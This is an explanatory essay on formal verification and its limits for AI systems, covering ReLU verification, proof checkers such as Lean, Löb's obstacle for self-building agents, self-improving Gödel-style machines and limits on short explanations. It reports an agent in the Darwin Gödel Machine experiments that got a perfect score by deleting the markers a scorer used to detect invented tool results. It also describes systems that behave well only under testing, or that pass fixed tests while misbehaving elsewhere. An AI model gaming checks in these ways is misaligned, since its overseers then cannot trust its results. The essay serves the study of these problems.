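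The best-known networks of that size belong to ACAS Xu, a system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a tool called *Reluplex* to check the networks. One specification required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved many of the specifications and found inputs that violated others, though some checks took hours.

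Reluplex avoids trying inputs one at a time by using the structure of the network. Each unit computes a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Within a region of inputs that make the same units' inputs positive, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input there breaks the specification. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ such regions, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex rules out most of them in bulk and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

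This shortcut can't always work if, as most computer scientists believe, no method can quickly solve every logic puzzle of the kind shown below. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input violates a specification of this kind is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a violation once it is found, but a method that quickly settled every case would also quickly solve a vast range of other problems, including puzzles like the following.

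Consider a puzzle in which we must set each of *a*, *b* and *c* to true (1) or false (0) so that a long list of rules holds, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if this rule is broken and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such unit per rule gives the number of broken rules. The inputs might also be fractions between 0 and 1, so for each input we also compute ReLU(*a* − ½) + ReLU(½ − *a*), which equals ½ only if *a* is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input breaks no rules and makes every one of these sums ½. A fast method for checking any ReLU network could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

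Verifying ReLU networks is intractable in the worst case, but people have been checking particular ones, the ACAS Xu networks, since 2017. Some writers draw more drastic conclusions from results of this type. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that verifying the safety of an AI system's behaviour is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for showing that no violation exists. It warns that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe, which is true in the worst case, as it is for ReLU networks in general.

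### How large a network can a tool check?

Most current tools calculate bounds on what a network can output. Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and the output ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − ½), and suppose the specification is that the output is never negative. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and ½, so the output lies between −½ and 1, which leaves open whether it can be negative. The tool then cuts the range of *x* in half. For *x* up to ½, the second unit is always 0, so the output can't be negative. For *x* above ½, the first unit is at least ½ and the second at most ½, so the output can't be negative there either. This proves the specification for every *x*. With a harder network, the tool keeps splitting the pieces it can't settle, and it may run out of time before it finishes.

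Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 organisers set 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The ACAS Xu networks, still in use as a benchmark, have 13,000 parameters each. Several image classifiers have between 2 and 4 million, and the largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. A tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing for it, so a network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool can settle every question about it.

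The properties being verified are also narrow. A typical problem is to determine whether changing each pixel of one image by up to some small amount could change the network's label. A proof that it couldn't applies only to that image and those small changes to it. The proof doesn't establish that the label is right, because the correct label comes from a person who looked at the picture. Nobody can specify exactly which arrays of pixels show a cat, so we can't use a tool to prove that a network recognises cats.

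Even a valid proof may not apply exactly to the network in use. Many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. An input whose output is very close to the border between allowed and forbidden may therefore violate the specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. The competition organisers ran every claimed violation in one fixed software environment. Under what Ladner and colleagues call a compromise, a tool still earned points if the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, but the organisers didn't use that result to penalise a rival that claimed a proof.

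A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing is about as risky as in SV-COMP. Some teams relax the guarantee anyway. Two tools from Vanderbilt University can switch to a statistical method that works on larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, which finished twelfth out of thirteen, tests well-chosen inputs and searches near the extremes. It sometimes reports that a specification holds based on the outputs it has computed, and its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound".

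Developers used Claude Code, chiefly with the language model Opus 4.8, to write most of the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months. When vibecheck reports a violation, it supplies the offending input, and anyone can run the network on that input to confirm it. No such simple test exists for a report that a specification holds, so users have to rely on code that a language model wrote.

### Good networks that no algorithm can find

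All of this assumes that somebody has already trained a network worth checking. For any continuous function, there is a network that approximates it as closely as we like. But Colbrook, Antun and Hansen prove in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022) that for some problems such a network exists but no training algorithm can produce it.

The problem is to reconstruct an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, as in a fast MRI scan. Many images fit the measurements, so a standard method picks the one whose values have the smallest sum of absolute values. The network should output that image. Its training data pairs measurements with their solutions, and the training algorithm can read this data to any finite number of digits.

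A problem with two unknowns shows how rounding the input can matter. Suppose we want the *x* and *y* with the smallest |*x*| + |*y*| such that *ax* + *y* = 1. If *a* is slightly more than 1, the best choice is *x* = 1/*a* and *y* = 0. If *a* is slightly less than 1, it is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Suppose an algorithm reads *a* rounded to more and more decimal places and keeps getting 1.000000. If it waits until it can tell which side of 1 *a* is on, it will never finish when *a* is exactly 1. If it stops after some number of digits, *a* could still be on either side, and no answer is close to both solutions. Worked examples don't help, because they give solutions to the rounded problem, where *a* may be on the other side of 1.

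For any whole number *K* above 2, Colbrook and colleagues construct a class of problems on which no algorithm can produce a network correct to *K* digits with probability above ½, the success rate of tossing a coin between two possible answers. An algorithm can reach *K* − 1 digits, but there is no limit on how much training data it may need. *K* − 2 digits are possible with as little as one training example. They also trained two kinds of network on such problems. In the class where three correct digits are impossible, the networks' errors stayed at about 0.003 and 0.0026, above the target of 0.001, however precise the data.

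The theorem would hold even for a machine that could solve the halting problem, because the obstacle is rounding rather than self-reference. How much it matters in practice depends on *K*. A radiologist, for example, doesn't need the sixth digit of a pixel's brightness. The theorem also concerns problems constructed to have this sudden jump between solutions. Under conditions typical of MRI, Colbrook and colleagues prove that an algorithm can build networks, which they call FIRENETs, that are accurate and stable, meaning that small changes to the measurements don't cause large changes to the image. In one test, an ordinary network trained on pictures of ellipses produced a false dark patch inside a white ellipse, and a FIRENET didn't.

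The theorem applies to particular classes of problems, so the University of Cambridge overstated it by announcing that the work showed AI generally suffers from inherent limitations due to a century-old mathematical paradox. The theorem does show that the existence of a good network doesn't mean enough training will find it. A related paper, *Computability of Optimizers* (2023), shows that no algorithm can always find the weights that minimise the training error of a certain small network. This result is about the weights, and a network with different weights might behave almost identically.

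### Sound, complete and tractable

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the difficulty of checking is permanent. In the first part of his preprint, which covers systems that don't change, he concludes that no checker of highly expressive systems is sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound checker never certifies an unsafe system, a complete checker certifies every safe one, and a tractable checker has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

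If the systems can take unlimited inputs, this follows from Rice's theorem. Real hardware is finite, so for that case he uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which says that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A program's run can be written as a grid, with a row for each time step and a column for each memory cell. A logical statement can then describe a grid in which each row follows from the last by the program's rules and the program eventually stops. A finite grid fits this description if and only if the program halts. The statement's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever, so an algorithm that listed all such truths would solve the halting problem.

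This argument concerns all finite configurations at once. For one fixed configuration, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle any question. He then argues that the search is intractable in the worst case because the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. He goes too far when he adds that every method must take exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE, a standard conjecture. The conjecture only rules out methods that run in polynomial time, and some running times grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

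He uses the example of chess, which is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any machine to examine. How hard a chess program is to verify depends on which property we want to prove. It may well be hopeless to prove that the program always plays the best move, but it is easy to prove that it never plays an illegal one if a short piece of code checks each move before it is played. The trilemma is correct for a checker that has to handle every system and every specification, but few people need such a checker.

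In practice, designers usually give up completeness. The Linux kernel, for instance, lets users load small programs to run inside it, but only if a built-in checker accepts them. The checker rejects many harmless programs because it can't prove they are harmless. Programmers then have to rewrite these programs until they pass.

### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can write a verifier for arbitrary AI systems, and propose building only systems that are certain to halt. By starting with components that have a proved property and combining them in ways that preserve it, one can build infinitely many systems with that property.

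A single pass through a network always halts, but an agent that calls a language model repeatedly until it decides its task is done may not. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, and they suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit. This limit is high, since a million processors, each doing a billion steps a second, would take about 38 years to reach it.

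They also claim that once halting is guaranteed, other properties become decidable too. This is true only if the inputs are limited in size, as they are in the network example. For example, suppose a program takes a whole number *n*, runs another program *P* for *n* steps, and prints "bad" if *P* has stopped by then. It halts for every *n*, but it prints "bad" for some *n* exactly when *P* halts. Deciding whether it ever prints "bad" is therefore as hard as the halting problem.

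Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee about one finite machine doesn't carry over to all the machines it might become. This objection matters for systems that rewrite their own code, but not when a company releases a fixed model with a fixed limit on its input. In that case, according to both papers, the question is decidable in principle but may take far too much computation to answer in practice.

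Melo and colleagues propose the less demanding approach of leaving the network unverified and filtering its outputs. A "judge", a program that encodes the specification, checks each output, and the system returns a harmless default if the output fails. The result meets the specification whatever the network does, provided that both the network and the judge halt. Filtering takes extra computing time and produces some useless answers. It can also miss harm when the system acts repeatedly, because a judge that checks one output at a time can pass a series of steps that are harmful only in combination. Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge as the main practical difficulty.

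### A model proposes and a checker decides

In mathematics, that judge already exists. Lean is a programming language in which people write both mathematical claims and their proofs, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. A very short example is

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that the order of addition makes no difference for natural numbers. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a result from Lean's library. A reader who trusts the kernel only has to understand the statement, however long the proof is and whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a random text generator.

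Google DeepMind used this arrangement for AlphaProof, a system that learned to write Lean proofs by trial and error, with the result of Lean's check as the reward. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in that year's contest and a companion system solved a fourth. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.

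The scale has since grown considerably. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). The same model produced both groups, so readers can rely more on the results with Lean proofs only because of the checker.

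Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker only has to check a proof it is given, not find one or judge the model. The time this takes grows roughly with the proof's length and the amount of calculation in it. If there is no proof, the system gives no answer. In Gumbau Mezquita's terms, it is sound and usually tractable but incomplete. It is also accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, as long as Lean's logic is sound and the kernel has no bugs.

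As with a termination witness, people can check the answer without being able to interpret the model. Mathematicians sometimes learn something from the proof, but a long machine-written proof can be as hard to follow as the model, even if Lean accepts it.

The guarantee covers the claim as written, which may not be what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem. Someone who forgets this convention can end up with a valid proof of the wrong statement. So a person who understands both the mathematics and the conventions has to read each claim, which takes a long time when there are hundreds of manuscripts.

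The same design works for software. A model can write a sorting program together with a proof that the output always contains the same items in the right order. The design doesn't work for a biography or medical advice, because nobody can state in Lean what makes them correct. Yao sees a general paradox here, since we use machine learning because we can't write down all the rules for what we want, but we would need those rules to make the result safe. He overlooks how much easier it can be to recognise a good answer than to produce one. A small program can check proofs, for example, even though nobody can write down rules for discovering them. His argument does apply to goals like "avoid harm", for which we lack even the rules for checking.

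### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems that act in the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that it is the only path to controllable AGI. They would build systems from components with proven safety properties and run them on hardware that enforces the rules. Melo and colleagues see their undecidability argument as support for this plan, because it counts against trying to fix an arbitrary system after it has been built.

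*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general, three-part approach to proving that an AI system is safe. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a bound on probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of an unacceptable effect per year.

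The case for proving a learned system correct is that testing can't cover situations nobody has foreseen, and that a capable system might behave well only while it is being tested. The standard objection used to be that formal proofs take too much work, but this objection is weaker now that models can write them. People can check those proofs without trusting the model that wrote them.

The sceptics mostly doubt the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world precisely enough for a proof about the description to give a strong guarantee about the world. This problem arose with the seL4 kernel, even though a processor is far easier to describe than a city or a human body. The kernel's original proof assumed that the hardware worked as described and didn't cover how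 long operations take. The proof was still valid after researchers disclosed Spectre in 2018, but it didn't rule out the attack, which uses timing differences to read secret data from ordinary processors.

Supporters can fairly answer that a rough world model with stated assumptions is better than none, and that engineers rely on one whenever they calculate the load on a bridge. But engineers have seen many bridges stand or fall, and nobody has comparable experience with systems more capable than people.

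The plan is more convincing for some specifications than for others. For a machine that makes DNA to order, engineers could plausibly prove that the control software never starts a job without a valid digital signature from a licensed laboratory, because that is a statement about software. The proof would assume that nobody had stolen the key or tampered with the machine. To prove that the machine never makes anything dangerous, they would need a model of what any DNA sequence could do in a living body, which biologists don't have.

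## Can a system prove that it or its successor is reliable?

A proof of correctness covers only one version of a program, so a changed program needs a new proof. When an AI system rewrites its own code or designs its replacement, the system itself is the obvious candidate to write that proof, but it would need grounds for trusting its own proofs. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out one of these grounds, because a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955.

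### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system of this kind, and let □P stand for "S proves P". One might expect S to be able to prove □P → P for every statement P, meaning "if S proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem is that

if S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

S can therefore prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P. For example, nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If ZF could prove "if ZF proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it could also prove the conjecture.

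The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose S proves □P → P, and let S⁺ be S with the extra axiom "P is false". Then S⁺ can prove that S does not prove P. But if S does not prove P, adding "P is false" to S cannot cause a contradiction, so S⁺ has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, S⁺ must be inconsistent. This means that "P is false" leads to a contradiction in S, so S proves P.

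### An agent that builds its successor

In traditional models of rational action, the agent is outside its environment and never has to reason about itself (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*). An agent that builds other agents does have to reason about itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a pattern of tiles.

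Suppose an agent looks after an archive and acts only if it has proved, in S, that the action will never lead to the archive's deletion. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would have little need for a successor. So it has to argue in general that the successor will take an action only if it has proved in S that the action is safe, and that the action will therefore be safe.

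The last step requires □P → P for every action the successor might take, where P is "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that all those actions are safe, including any that would delete the archive. If S proves only true statements, the agent can't complete the argument, so it never builds the successor, even though the successor would be exactly as careful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

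The agent can complete the argument if the successor reasons in a weaker system. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Let PA₀ be PA itself, let PA₁ be PA₀ plus the axiom "PA₀ is consistent", let PA₂ be PA₁ plus "PA₁ is consistent", and so on. An agent that uses PA₃ can justify a successor that uses PA₂ as follows, provided the axioms describe the archive and its surroundings exactly:

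1. Suppose PA₂ proves that some action never leads to deletion.
2. If the action did lead to deletion, there would be a finite record of the events up to that point. PA₂ could check the record and prove that the deletion happens.
3. PA₂ would then have proved a contradiction.
4. PA₂ is consistent, by an axiom of PA₃, so the action is safe.

The PA₂ agent can build a PA₁ agent in the same way, and the PA₁ agent can build a PA₀ agent, where the chain stops. Starting from PA₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand generations. The first agent could even assume that every system on the list is consistent and pick a number when it builds its successor, but each later generation must then use a lower number, so the chain still ends.

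The last agent in the chain can still produce nearly all the proofs that software engineers need, since PA is strong enough for them. It can also approve some successor designs. If the successor's hardware can read the archive but not write to it, PA can prove the archive safe whatever the successor believes. The obstacle arises only when safety depends on the successor's proofs being right. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the descent, though they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

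### Arithmetic that proves its own consistency

Some formal systems can prove their own consistency because they use less arithmetic than Gödel's second theorem requires. Dan Willard began constructing such systems in the 1990s. They use subtraction and division as basic operations in place of addition and multiplication. Such a system can express 6 × 7 = 42 by stating that 42 divided by 7 is 6, but it cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

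That gap matters because multiplication makes numbers grow fast. Doubling 2 a hundred times gives a number with 102 bits, while squaring it a hundred times gives one with about 10³⁰ bits. Gödel's argument represents proofs as numbers and depends on the existence of some very large ones.

An agent with this kind of self-trust would be severely limited, because it couldn't prove that a program for multiplying two numbers always finishes with an answer. Step 2 of the argument above might also fail, because it encodes a whole run of events as a number that the system may be unable to prove exists. A system's proof of its own consistency is also poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent.

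### Probabilities instead of proofs

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced proof with probability in *Logical Induction*. The probability their reasoner gives to a statement about its own uncertainty settles near 80%. The reasoner treats probabilities as prices in a betting market, where a ticket for a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast, and each day the reasoner sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

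That condition implies that the price of each statement converges. It also implies that if a fast program can generate a series of theorems, their prices approach one dollar, often long before anyone finds the proofs. One such series is "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most *n* symbols", so the reasoner becomes increasingly confident in PA without proving it consistent.

The reasoner also comes to trust its own later opinions. Roughly, for a late enough day *n* and a later day *m*,

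Prob*ₙ*(P, given that Prob*ₘ*(P) > 90%) is at least about 90%.

If the reasoner kept pricing such statements at 70%, a trader could repeatedly buy at 70 cents and sell for more than 90 on day *m*. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of trust, because the reasoner concludes only that P is about as likely as it will later seem, not that P is true.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the reasoner has no way to know when they have begun to hold. Its beliefs may be badly wrong on any given day. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. The theorem covers the reasoner's beliefs about its own later beliefs, but an agent needs more than that to approve a successor with a different design.

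Small risks can also add up. If a system makes a million changes to itself and each independently has a 99.9999% chance of being harmless, the chance that all are harmless is about 37%. This is the best reason to want proofs about a system that modifies itself very often. It is a much weaker reason for a company that releases a new model every few months and can withdraw it.

### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

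A decade before the work on tiling agents, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a self-improving program that relies entirely on proof. One part of it works on a task, such as controlling a robot, while another searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever is known about the environment, and the program's own initial code. The machine looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it at a stated time gives a higher expected reward than carrying on, and switches once it finds both. The new program may replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

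"Carrying on" includes any improvement the searcher might find later, so a proved switch is also better than waiting for one. Schmidhuber calls these changes globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent.

Some proofs of this kind are easy. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial software starts with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever.

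Finding a less obvious proof could take extremely long. The searcher tries short programs that generate proofs and gives longer ones a smaller share of its time. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of that time. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the right program needs, but here the constant is around 10²⁰.

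Löb's theorem is also an obstacle here. To prove that a new program is better, the machine must account for the rewrites that program will make later, which will depend on proofs the machine hasn't found yet. It may therefore need to assume that whatever its axioms prove is true. It can sometimes avoid this assumption because it only has to compare two options. If a change only doubles the speed of a subroutine, the machine will probably find the same proofs later with or without the change, so whether those proofs are right has little effect on the comparison.

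Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and adds that humans can't do much either if no proof exists. But people often adopt useful changes without proof, by trying them out.

### The same idea with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a self-improving system on that principle in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot be proven beneficial in practice. For instance, a new testing tool may help a coding agent built on one language model but confuse an agent built on another.

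The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants. The agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy then attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the more promising copies go on to larger sets of up to 200 tasks.

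Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The table compares the original agent with the best one from each run. In the last two rows, the SWE-bench agent uses a different model from the one it evolved with.

| Benchmark | Model | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
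| Polyglot, full set | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The models are old, but each row compares the same model with and without the evolved code, so the gains come from the code. The useful changes were mundane ones in which the agents learned to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed agent to write the changes, progress soon tapered off. Progress also suffered when they dropped the archive and always modified the latest agent, because one bad change then made later improvements harder. With the archive, the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their parents.

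Test scores can also overstate a top-scoring agent's ability. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the best agent scored 38.0%, about seven points more than on the full set. Some of that gap may be chance, but picking the highest scorer out of many agents tends to select a lucky one. In a side experiment on stopping agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't run, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results.

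The system couldn't change the language model, the way it chose parents, or the benchmark, so it modified much less of itself than Schmidhuber's machine could. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is not always true. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that they therefore use a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. But a better measure may not be enough. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that when programs can refer to themselves, closing the gap between a score and the real goal also requires restricting the computation, for example by limiting how many changes the system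 may propose.

### Does a safety certificate survive self-modification?

In the second half of his preprint, Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can preserve a safety certificate through unrestricted self-modification. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. The rule can be any computable one that always gives an answer and treats identically behaving programs the same way.

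Suppose the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and stays so under the rule. Then the rule changes the status of some programs but not others. Whether a program keeps its status depends only on what it does, so this is a semantic property, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita's own example contradicts his inference that no algorithm can decide whether a program's safety certificate will survive a modification rule, even for programs already known to be safe. In the example, a program is safe if it finishes on every input, and the rule makes it loop forever on every input except 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "the certificate will not survive" is right about every certified program. The undecidable cases all involve uncertified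 programs.

A different rule does support his conclusion. Suppose a program, given the input 0, prints the text of another program Q. The rule replaces it with a version that, on input *n*, runs Q for *n* steps, loops forever if Q has stopped by then, and otherwise prints 0. A program that only prints a text is easy to certify as always finishing. But the next version finishes on every input if and only if Q runs forever, so predicting whether it also always finishes means solving the halting problem.

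So under some rules, nobody can always predict whether safety will last. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is narrow, not general. Yet a program that finishes on every input could keep rewriting itself to add 1 to its previous answers. Its behaviour would never stop changing, and every version would provably finish. He concedes that restricting the rules can avoid his theorem, though this removes some capacity for self-improvement.

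Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing is more of a concern for systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Suppose a verifier tests version *t* on the inputs 0 to *t* and approves it if it passes them all. Each version in a series could behave well on exactly the inputs it is tested on and misbehave on all others, and the verifier would approve every one. The same could happen with any finite set of tests chosen in advance. He doesn't claim that this is likely to happen by accident.

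Tests drawn at random after each change are harder to evade. A version that fails on 1% of inputs has an 87% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests. If it fails on only one input in a million, the chance drops to 0.02%, so the tests would almost always miss such a rare fault.

He also argues that having a second AI system supervise the first doesn't help. A weaker supervisor will miss some violations, and an equally capable one needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But the weaker supervisor in his proof only looks at samples of behaviour. A proof checker reads the program's code and a proof about all its behaviour, so it can be far simpler than the system it supervises.

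### Changes that come with proofs

Suppose a system may propose any new version of itself, but a fixed gate installs a new version only if it comes with a proof, in the formal system S, that it meets the specification. If somebody has proved the first version correct and S proves only true statements about programs, then every version the gate installs is correct, however many times the system changes. The system can become much more capable through these changes.

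Like Lean's kernel, the gate only has to check the proof it is given. It will reject some harmless improvements, and the system has to wait for each check before running the new version. The gate also needs a specification, so the method suits a compiler better than a chatbot.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach under its usual name, proof-carrying code, and objects that nothing guarantees in general that the repeated checks will be correct. The objection is weak against a gate that can refuse changes, but stronger against S itself, which might be unsound. However, people can examine S once, before the system makes any changes.

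Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this either, because each proof is about what the new version does and need not assume that everything S proves is true. People outside the system make that assumption when they choose S for the gate.

Replacing the gate takes more care. If the new gate is only a faster checker for S, the system can prove that anything the new gate accepts has a proof the old gate would accept. That proof compares two programs and doesn't depend on whether S is right. If the new gate uses stronger axioms, there may be no way to justify them in S, so people have to decide whether to trust them.

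Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa already upgrades itself in this way. It begins with a small proof checker and replaces it with more powerful ones. Before each replacement, the current checker must accept a proof that the new one accepts only statements that the original rules could prove. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2015), Davis and Magnus Myreen also proved that those original rules never lead to a false theorem. They used a separate, stronger logic because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Milawa couldn't have proved this about itself.

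## Can a short explanation be completely faithful to a complex model?

People can rely on a program with a checked proof without understanding how the program works. Many also want to know how a system reaches its answers, and for a system with billions of weights they need an explanation much shorter than the system itself. Several researchers argue that any explanation short enough to read must omit or misstate part of what the system does.

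### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy (2019) makes the argument informally in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that some decisions of an advanced AI have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible, and "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

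His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. A full account would list all hundred facts and every weight, which would amount to a copy of the network. An account that mentions only the two most influential facts leaves out 98 others that also contributed, and the network might have decided differently on those two alone.

An explanation can be complete without mentioning every input. Suppose a network takes in 100 facts about each applicant and refuses everyone whose debts are more than ten times their income, whatever the other 98 facts are. Then "your debts are more than ten times your income" fully explains the refusal. Not every network's decisions can be fully explained this briefly.

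Yampolskiy also gives a more formal argument, in which he treats a decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a string. Since some strings can't be compressed, he concludes that some decisions have no short and accurate explanation. But this doesn't show that any trained model's decisions are among those strings. The argument also assumes that an explanation must let the reader reconstruct the model, though most refused applicants want less than that. Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, but objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision.

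### Anything simpler than the model differs from it somewhere

Rao measures the complexity of a model f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), here the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. If an explanation g has K(g) < K(f), then g differs from f on at least one input. Otherwise, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

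K(f) can be far smaller than the network. A network with a billion weights may have learned only to add two numbers, in which case `a + b` is a short and completely faithful explanation. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out short explanations of large models. Since no algorithm computes K(f), there is no general way to tell whether a model has a shorter description that nobody has found.

How wrong a simpler explanation must be also depends on the model. At one extreme is a table of random yes-or-no answers, one for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of twenty yes-or-no facts. The counting in Rao's proof shows that for almost every such table, any explanation up to about 18% of the table's length, or 189,000 bits, is wrong about at least a quarter of the entries. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong. An explanation could copy 90%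 of the table, answer "no" for the rest, and get only about 5% of the entries wrong.

### Inputs that never come up

Rao also claims that an explanation simpler than the model must have some average error over the inputs that occur in practice. This can be false when some inputs never occur.

Suppose a fan controller reads a sensor with 1,024 possible values, but only the values 0 to 99 ever occur. For those values, it turns the fan on if the reading is above 60. For each of the other 924, its behaviour is arbitrary, as if decided by a coin toss. A complete description of the controller almost certainly needs about 924 bits for the arbitrary part alone. But the rule `x > 60` takes only 48 bits and correctly predicts what the controller does for every value that occurs.

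Rao's proof assumes that if such a rule existed, one could describe f more briefly by storing the simple version with a list of corrections. Here the corrections alone take about 924 bits, so storing f this way saves nothing. His claim does hold if every input has some chance of occurring, although the average error may then be very small.

Much of a trained network's complexity could affect only its behavior on inputs unlike its training data, since training gives it little guidance there. An explanation can safely leave out that complexity only as long as such inputs do not occur. A broken sensor can produce them, and attackers look for inputs that the system's owners never considered.

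### Smooth models and local explanations

Many useful models, unlike random tables, give similar outputs for similar inputs. Suppose a model has *d* inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its outputs at any two points differ by at most *L* times the distance between them. To explain the model to within an error *δ*, Rao divides the input space into cubes and lists the model's output at the centre of each. With *m* cubes along each side, no point is further than √*d*/(2*m*) from the centre of its cube. The error is therefore within *δ* if *m* is at least *L*√*d*/(2*δ*), and the list has *mᵈ* entries.

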